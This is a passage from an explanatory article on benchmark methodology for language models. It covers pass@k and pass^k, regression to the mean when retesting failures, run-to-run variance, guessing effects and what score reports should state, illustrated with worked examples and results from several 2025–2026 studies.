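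With a shared seed, the software uses the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favors the letter B favors it in many answers. With shared examples, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the examples' answers. To avoid these false patterns, researchers can give each answer its own seed and either keep the examples fixed or draw them separately for each question. The method can still miss small groups of linked questions. In simulations, it detected a link between nine questions at most a quarter of the time.

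Comparisons between models can be misleading in a similar way. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern among the 24 models followed the letter of the correct answer and hardly depended on the question's subject. Much of its strength also came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions, a weak pattern remained, but it was no longer significant after Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives.

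Unreadable answers can also create patterns. In Ali's comparison, only 1.3% of the answers were unreadable, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions, so dropping every affected question would have removed nearly half the test.

### Reading the reasoning for a common faulty step

Reading several failed solutions side by side can show where they go wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found two recurring mistakes this way. In an example of one, an older Claude model (3.5 Sonnet) was asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. It correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get exactly 737, but then rounded up to 738, reasoning that a school can't hire part of a bus.

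The second mistake involved questions about which of two events happened later. Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning put the events in the right order, but its answer was the earlier one, so it had the historical facts right and went wrong on what the question asked for.

A step that appears in a few failed solutions might be a coincidence, so Vendrow and colleagues generated new questions of the same kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models failed more than 85% of the new questions about events. Claude made the rounding mistake in 20% of new problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors.

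Sampling each new problem several times would show whether this 20% comes from random errors or from systematic failures on a fifth of the problems. The evaluator should also read some successful solutions to the same question, because a step that appears just as often in them is unlikely to have caused the failures.

### Describing errors as edits to a correct program

Reading solutions by hand is impractical when there are thousands of failures. LeGris and colleagues automated part of the work for ARC. For each puzzle, they started with a program that solves it correctly. For every wrong grid a model produced, they had a language model propose 15 sets of changes to the program, each affecting no more than eight lines. They ran the altered programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong grid, allowing a difference of up to two cells in all but the smallest grids.

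The researchers first removed near misses and grids that copied the puzzle. The method then reproduced 51.5% of the remaining wrong grids from Qwen3.5-27B and 54.4% to 62.8% of those from GPT-OSS-120B, depending on reasoning effort.

In one puzzle, also given to people, the rule is to color the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer colored the rightmost shape red. A program that always colors the rightmost shape red gets the first two examples right and the third wrong, which shows that the answer did not account for the third example.

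Some errors may come from ambiguous puzzles, which a count of failures can't show. For 7.3% of Qwen's reproduced errors, the altered program matched every example in the puzzle and differed from the official solution only on the final grid. These answers follow a rule that the examples allow, so the puzzle is arguably at fault. The figure was 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort and 1.1% at low effort, so a larger share of the errors from more capable settings may not be real errors.

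The programs can also reveal similarities between different wrong answers. Qwen's 575 wrong answers included 457 different grids, so comparing the grids alone would show little repetition. Yet on the 56 puzzles that the researchers used to compare models with people, 64% of Qwen's reproduced errors were of one type. The altered program performed the right kind of operation but based it on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it was.

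A program that reproduces a wrong grid may not be the rule the model followed, because different programs can produce the same grid. The researchers tested the method on 148 errors they had created. When it could change up to three lines, it reproduced nearly all of them, but it found the exact program behind the error only about two thirds of the time and named the right type of error 76% of the time. Because the method replaces lines but never adds any, it probably misses errors in which the model applied a more complicated rule than the correct one.

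An evaluator could test a proposed program by running it on a new grid for the same puzzle. If the program produces a wrong answer and the model then gives the same answer in most samples, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

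## Reading a benchmark score based on one sample per question

All the checks in the last section need the individual answers, but most readers of a benchmark result see only a score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, typically give one accuracy figure from one run. That figure is an unbiased estimate of how often the model will be right if someone asks it each question once, but it gives much less information about what happens when someone asks again.

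### Two models that both score 90%

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have an expected single-sample score of 90%, but they differ on measures that use several samples. For a question with success rate p, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^k, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k samples are correct, p^k. For a whole benchmark, evaluators average these values over the questions.

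| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample score | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 65.6% | 90% |
| Majority vote of 15 | almost 100% | 90% |

Retries and voting improve Model A's results because all its errors are random. They don't help Model B, but a user who has seen Model B answer a question correctly can rely on it to answer that question correctly again.

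The two models are the extreme cases. For any model with an average success rate of 90%, pass^4 lies between 65.6% and 90%, and pass@4 lies between 90% and 99.99%. The score also limits how many systematic failures there can be. A question with a systematic failure has a p of at most 0.5, so the model loses at least half a point on it on average. A model that scores 90% on 100 questions loses ten points, so at most 20 of the questions can be systematic failures. In general, the share of systematic failures is at most twice the error rate.

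A second run is enough to tell the two models apart, because its results would differ from the first run's on about 18% of the questions for model A and on none for model B.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator who has drawn n samples for a question and found c of them correct can estimate both measures for any k up to n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

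C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples. The first fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample, and the second is the share that contain only correct ones. If five of six samples are correct, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six. Every choice includes at least one correct sample, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1. Only five of the choices leave out the wrong sample, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

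*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proves that the formula for pass@k is unbiased and warns that replacing p with the observed share c/n in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. The same substitution makes estimates of pass^k too high on average. With six samples per question, it would give model A an average pass^4 of 72% instead of 65.6%.

Calculating from the benchmark average is a worse mistake, because raising 90% to the fourth power gives 65.6% for both models, although model B's true value is 90%. The calculation has to start from the results for each question.

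Both formulas also assume that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption fails if one attempt changes the conditions for the next. An agent that cancels a booking on its first attempt can't cancel it on the second, so the evaluator has to restore the database between attempts.

### Which measure fits which use

The right measure depends on what will happen to the model's answers:

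| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often is a single answer right? | single-sample score |
| Will one of k attempts work, if a reliable check can identify it? | pass@k |
| Will the model succeed k times in a row? | pass^k |
| How often is the most common of K answers right? | majority vote |

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k for this reason. It recommends pass@k for tasks such as programming, where tests can pick out a working solution, and pass^k for customer service, where every customer needs the right result the first time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* makes a similar distinction between assistance and automation. A coding assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful because a programmer reviews its work. If an agent works without review, unpredictable failures in the other 10% may be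 unacceptable.

These measures can differ widely. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and software checked whether the records were correct afterwards. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times, so on nearly four fifths of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

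Claude Opus 5 had a single-sample score of 66.5% and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If its success rate had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed about 0.03% of them on all 20. Its results are therefore much closer to those of model B, which repeats its successes and failures.

Two other models in the study had nearly the same score, GPT-6 Astra with 58.3% and Kimi-K3 with 57.4%. Their published standard errors are 2.03 and 1.55 points, and a larger standard error here means that success rates differ more from task to task. From these figures, the variance formula for several samples per question gives intraclass correlations of about 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.47 for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra thus mostly succeeds and fails on the same tasks each time, while Kimi-K3's results vary much more between attempts. Part of the variation between attempts comes from the simulated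 customers, because another language model writes their replies.

### Why one run gives a poor list of weaknesses

Developers often look for a model's weaknesses by reading through the questions it failed. In the earlier example with 950 easier and 50 hard questions, 54% of the failures in a single run are random errors. All of model A's failures are random errors. It fails about ten questions in every hundred, but on average only one of those ten fails again in a second run, while model B fails the same ten both times.

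The score can stay nearly the same between runs while the list of failures changes. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports two runs of Claude Opus 5 on 18 problems that contained a deliberate flaw. One type of verdict occurred nine times in the first run and eight times in the second, but the verdict changed on seven of the 18 problems, four in one direction and three in the other.

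A difference between models can also disappear when the comparison is repeated. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes single runs in which two older models each appeared to differ from their newer versions. The researchers repeated the comparisons about a day later, and only one difference held.

### Regression to the mean

Questions that a model has failed once look easier when it tries them again, an effect called regression to the mean. A model can fail because a question is hard or because of bad luck, so choosing the failed questions selects for both. The questions are just as hard on the second attempt, but the model usually isn't as unlucky, so its score on them tends to rise.

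The size of the effect follows from the success rates. A question with success rate p ends up on the list of failures with probability 1 − p, and the model then answers it correctly with probability p. The expected score on the failed questions is therefore

average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

which is the sampling variance divided by the error rate. When each question has only one wrong answer, this equals the error-incoherence, which was 61% for the benchmark with 950 easier and 50 hard questions. It is 90% for model A and zero for model B. The opposite happens to the questions that the model got right, where the score drops from 100% to 94% on the second attempt.

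Retesting only the failed questions can make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a developer collects the 87 or so questions that the model failed, rewrites the prompt and runs them again. About 53 of the answers will be right even if the new prompt has no effect. To avoid this, the developer can run the old prompt again on the same questions and compare the two new results, or test the new prompt on the full benchmark.

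A stricter rule for selecting questions reduces the problem but misses more of the hard questions. If the developer keeps only questions that the model fails four times in a row, about 20 of the 1,000 remain. Nearly all of them are hard, and the model scores about 20% on them when sampled again. But the list leaves out 30 of the 50 hard questions, because the model got each of them right at least once.

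### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Some benchmarks consist entirely of questions that models have failed before. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published one such benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam*. It tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details, such as the names or the picture, but require the same skill.

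The researchers drew six samples per question from each of 18 models and used the formulas above with k = 4. Their main measure is the probability that four samples for each of the four questions in a family are all correct, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. These are the results for the five best models and two others:

| Model | Single-sample score | pass@4 | pass^4 | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
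| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score about 97% on one sample but average 85.8% when all 16 answers in a question family have to be right. Most of this drop could occur without random errors. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions, each in a different family, and always answered the rest correctly would pass 88% of the families. If every answer instead had an independent 97% chance of being right, the model would pass only 61%. The top models' average is much closer to the first case.

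GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example, with a pass@4 and pass^4 that differ by only 0.4 points, so nearly all its errors come from questions it fails every time. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference is 31 points. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure comes from questions with no correct answer in six samples, and the rest comes from questions that a model sometimes got right.

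### Failures on one variant of a question

The families also show whether a model fails at a skill or only at one version of a question. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six samples. If its failures on the questions in a family were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would pass 77.4% of the families, close to its actual 80.5%. A failure on one version is therefore weak evidence that the model will fail the others. The variants are about as hard as the original questions.

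But different models often fail the same variant of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 samples. The other three variants together had 11 wrong answers in 324 samples. Something about the commonly failed variant, such as a detail in the picture, causes the failures. When so many models fail one variant, an evaluator should recheck the answer key, although this family had passed the researchers' own review.

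Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models' failures on these tasks are rarely due to a lack of ability. They point out that the 12 best models gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 99.3% to 100% of the question families. This is weak evidence, because a model could fail three of a family's four questions every time and still pass. The pass@4 for single questions is more informative. It is 97% to 98% for the top five models, so they failed 2% to 3% of the questions on all four attempts.

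More reasoning mainly removed random errors. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of questions at least once in four attempts (pass@4) at both low and highest reasoning effort, but the share it solved all four times (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. Extra reasoning usually made less difference on questions about pictures. Going from low to high effort raised the share of families that Gemini 4 Carbon passed from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

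### Refusals and unfinished answers

A rule that requires 16 correct answers is sensitive to samples that contain no answer. Of the 5,823 failed samples in the study, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% hit the limit on output length. Errors in the evaluation software caused 0.1%.

Rare refusals can still lower the result noticeably. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of samples, but this reduced the share of families it passed from 67.4% to 63.0%. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran out of space in 2.0% of samples, spread over 14.7% of families. Counting every refusal, unfinished answer and software error as correct would raise each model's score by no more than five points and swap only three pairs of neighbors in the ranking. The true effect is probably smaller, since the models might have gotten some of those questions wrong anyway.

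The accuracy of the grading software matters more because the whole family fails if the software rejects one correct answer out of 16. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers marked wrong, and it judged only 3% of them to be possibly correct.

### How the researchers chose the questions

An original question was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four samples. If all five models had a 95% success rate on a question, there would be a 64% chance of at least one failure in the 20 samples, so some questions that models usually answer correctly were probably included because of random errors. The rule for variants was similar but used seven models and therefore 28 samples.

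The benchmark is thus harder for models than a typical set of easy questions, and a score of 97% on it doesn't mean that a model gets 3% of everyday questions wrong. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so random errors by those models can't have caused a question to be included at that stage. Such errors may have had a small influence later, because the researchers used the tested models' answers to help check the questions and decide which variant to drop from each family. Scores could therefore still regress somewhat toward the mean on a second run.

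For the human comparison, four people answered each original question, and the researchers kept a question only if at least three got it right. Individual accuracy was 80.3% before this and other quality checks and 90.8% on the remaining questions. The 90.8% comes from the same answers used to select the questions, so new participants would probably score somewhat lower. The best models beat both figures with a single sample per question. Nobody tested whether people could get all 16 answers right, so the study doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people.

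### When a second run changes the ranking

Random variation between runs can also rank the wrong model first. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated every test 30 times to compare 12 models, and also ten strategies for using a single small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Some strategies simply ask for an answer, while others have the model explore and evaluate many partial solutions. The tests covered six tasks, including mathematics puzzles, programming and questions that require facts from several texts.

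On the last of these tasks, the scores of the leading strategies overlapped so much that the best strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. The best model beat its closest competitor in 88% of runs. If the scores are normally distributed, averaging five runs of each strategy would put the better one ahead about 95% of the time.

The researchers then lowered the temperature to zero for some of the strategies. The scores varied about as much from run to run as at 0.7, and in several cases more, so setting the temperature to zero can't replace repeated runs. The researchers don't identify the cause but suggest the provider's servers and random choices within the strategies may contribute. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised the average scores without making the scores more stable.

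Potatmitis and colleagues also broke down the variation in results for individual questions by source. Differences between entire runs, where a model does better or worse on all questions at once, explained only about 1%. About a quarter remained unexplained after they accounted for the task, the question, the model or strategy, and the length of the answers. This remainder includes chance differences between individual samples, so most of the randomness seems to affect each question separately.

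### Consistency in AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how consistently agents behave. They ran 15 models, dating from 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each of 165 tool-use tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Agents that solved a task on one attempt often failed it on another. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and ability to predict failure improved only a little.

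Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent outcomes are by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is a task's success rate. The value is 1 for a task that always has the same outcome and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. Model A would score 0.64 and model B would score 1. With only five runs per task, the measure is too high on average because observed success rates vary by chance. A task with p = 0.5 gets about 0.2 instead of 0. Too few runs therefore do not explain the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues report.

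The measure gives the same credit for always failing as for always succeeding, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, which makes their results vary. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail more of the tasks every time.

The researchers set the temperature to zero where possible. They say this may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy. They also left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Results on the remaining tasks were more accurate and easier to predict, but not always more consistent.

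Newer models seem to repeat their results more often. On Humanity's First Exam, pass@4 and pass^4 differed by 10.2 points for GPT-5.5, one of the most recent models in the Princeton study, and by 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, the intraclass correlation works out to about 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.4 nevertheless had the higher average score.

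### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can come from guessing when a question has few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gives a pass@4 of 68% and a pass@16 of 99%. Guessing gives a pass^4 of only 0.4%, so it hardly affects measures that require repeated success.

Open questions can have the same problem if a few answers are very common. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, studied 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Earlier work had found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. For comparison, Yona and colleagues guessed the most common answers from the dataset's training problems, without looking at the problems being tested. With the same number of attempts, this method solved more problems than any of the Pythia models.

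Of ten inspected solutions in which the largest of these models reached the correct answer, nine had faulty reasoning. In one of these, the model was calculating how far two cyclists had ridden, and its steps were meaningless but happened to produce the right number of miles.

Guessing explained less of a stronger model's success. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct found the correct answer to 97% of the problems, while guessing from the list of common answers found 73%. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 answers from the list reached 91%, so the model's first ten samples provided most of its advantage over guessing. Evaluators who report pass@k for a large k should therefore also report the score from simple guessing.

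An occasional correct answer may not be a pure guess, but it doesn't show that the model knows the fact. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, asked models questions about local culture in 11 language groups and sampled up to 32 answers to each question. The best samples scored far higher than the worst, which for right-or-wrong answers corresponds to a large gap between pass@k (at least one sample is correct) and pass^k (every sample is correct). A user who gets only one answer can't tell whether the model would repeat it.

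### What a score report should include

To interpret a score, readers first need to know how many samples the evaluator drew per question and how the evaluator combined them. "90% with four samples" could mean the average of four runs, the accuracy of a vote, or the share of questions with at least one correct answer or with all four correct. For model A, these four scores range from 65.6% to 99.99%.

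The report should also list the settings that affect p: the exact model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, output length limit and any tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording these for each attempt, along with the task and outcome, so that others can trace a change in the results to its cause. It also recommends calculating the cost per success by dividing the total spent on all attempts, including failed attempts and review, by the number of successes.

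Refusals and other missing answers need their own category, because counting them as wrong answers can change which model looks better informed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 39.5% of all questions and GPT-5.2 on 44.5%, but Claude Opus 4.7 declined to commit to an answer 38.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.2. Among the questions each model answered, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 64.5% and GPT-5.2 on 46.4%.

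A report should state whether a confidence interval applies to the questions tested or to new ones like them. With five samples for each of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example, the average would be 91.3%, give or take 0.6 points for the same questions and 1.2 points for new ones.

Finally, the report should show how success rates vary across questions. A count of the correct samples per question is enough. With five samples for each of 1,000 questions, the expected counts for the three example models are:

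| Correct samples out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 590 | 328 | 73 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Model with 950 easier and 50 hard questions | 735 | 194 | 23 | 11 | 21 | 16 |

The table shows 100 questions that model B always fails and no such group for model A. In the last row, about 48 questions have two or fewer correct samples, and all but one of them are among the 50 hard ones. Readers can use these six numbers to calculate the average score, as well as pass@k and pass^k for any k up to five. They also need the answers themselves to calculate the result of a vote when wrong answers differ.
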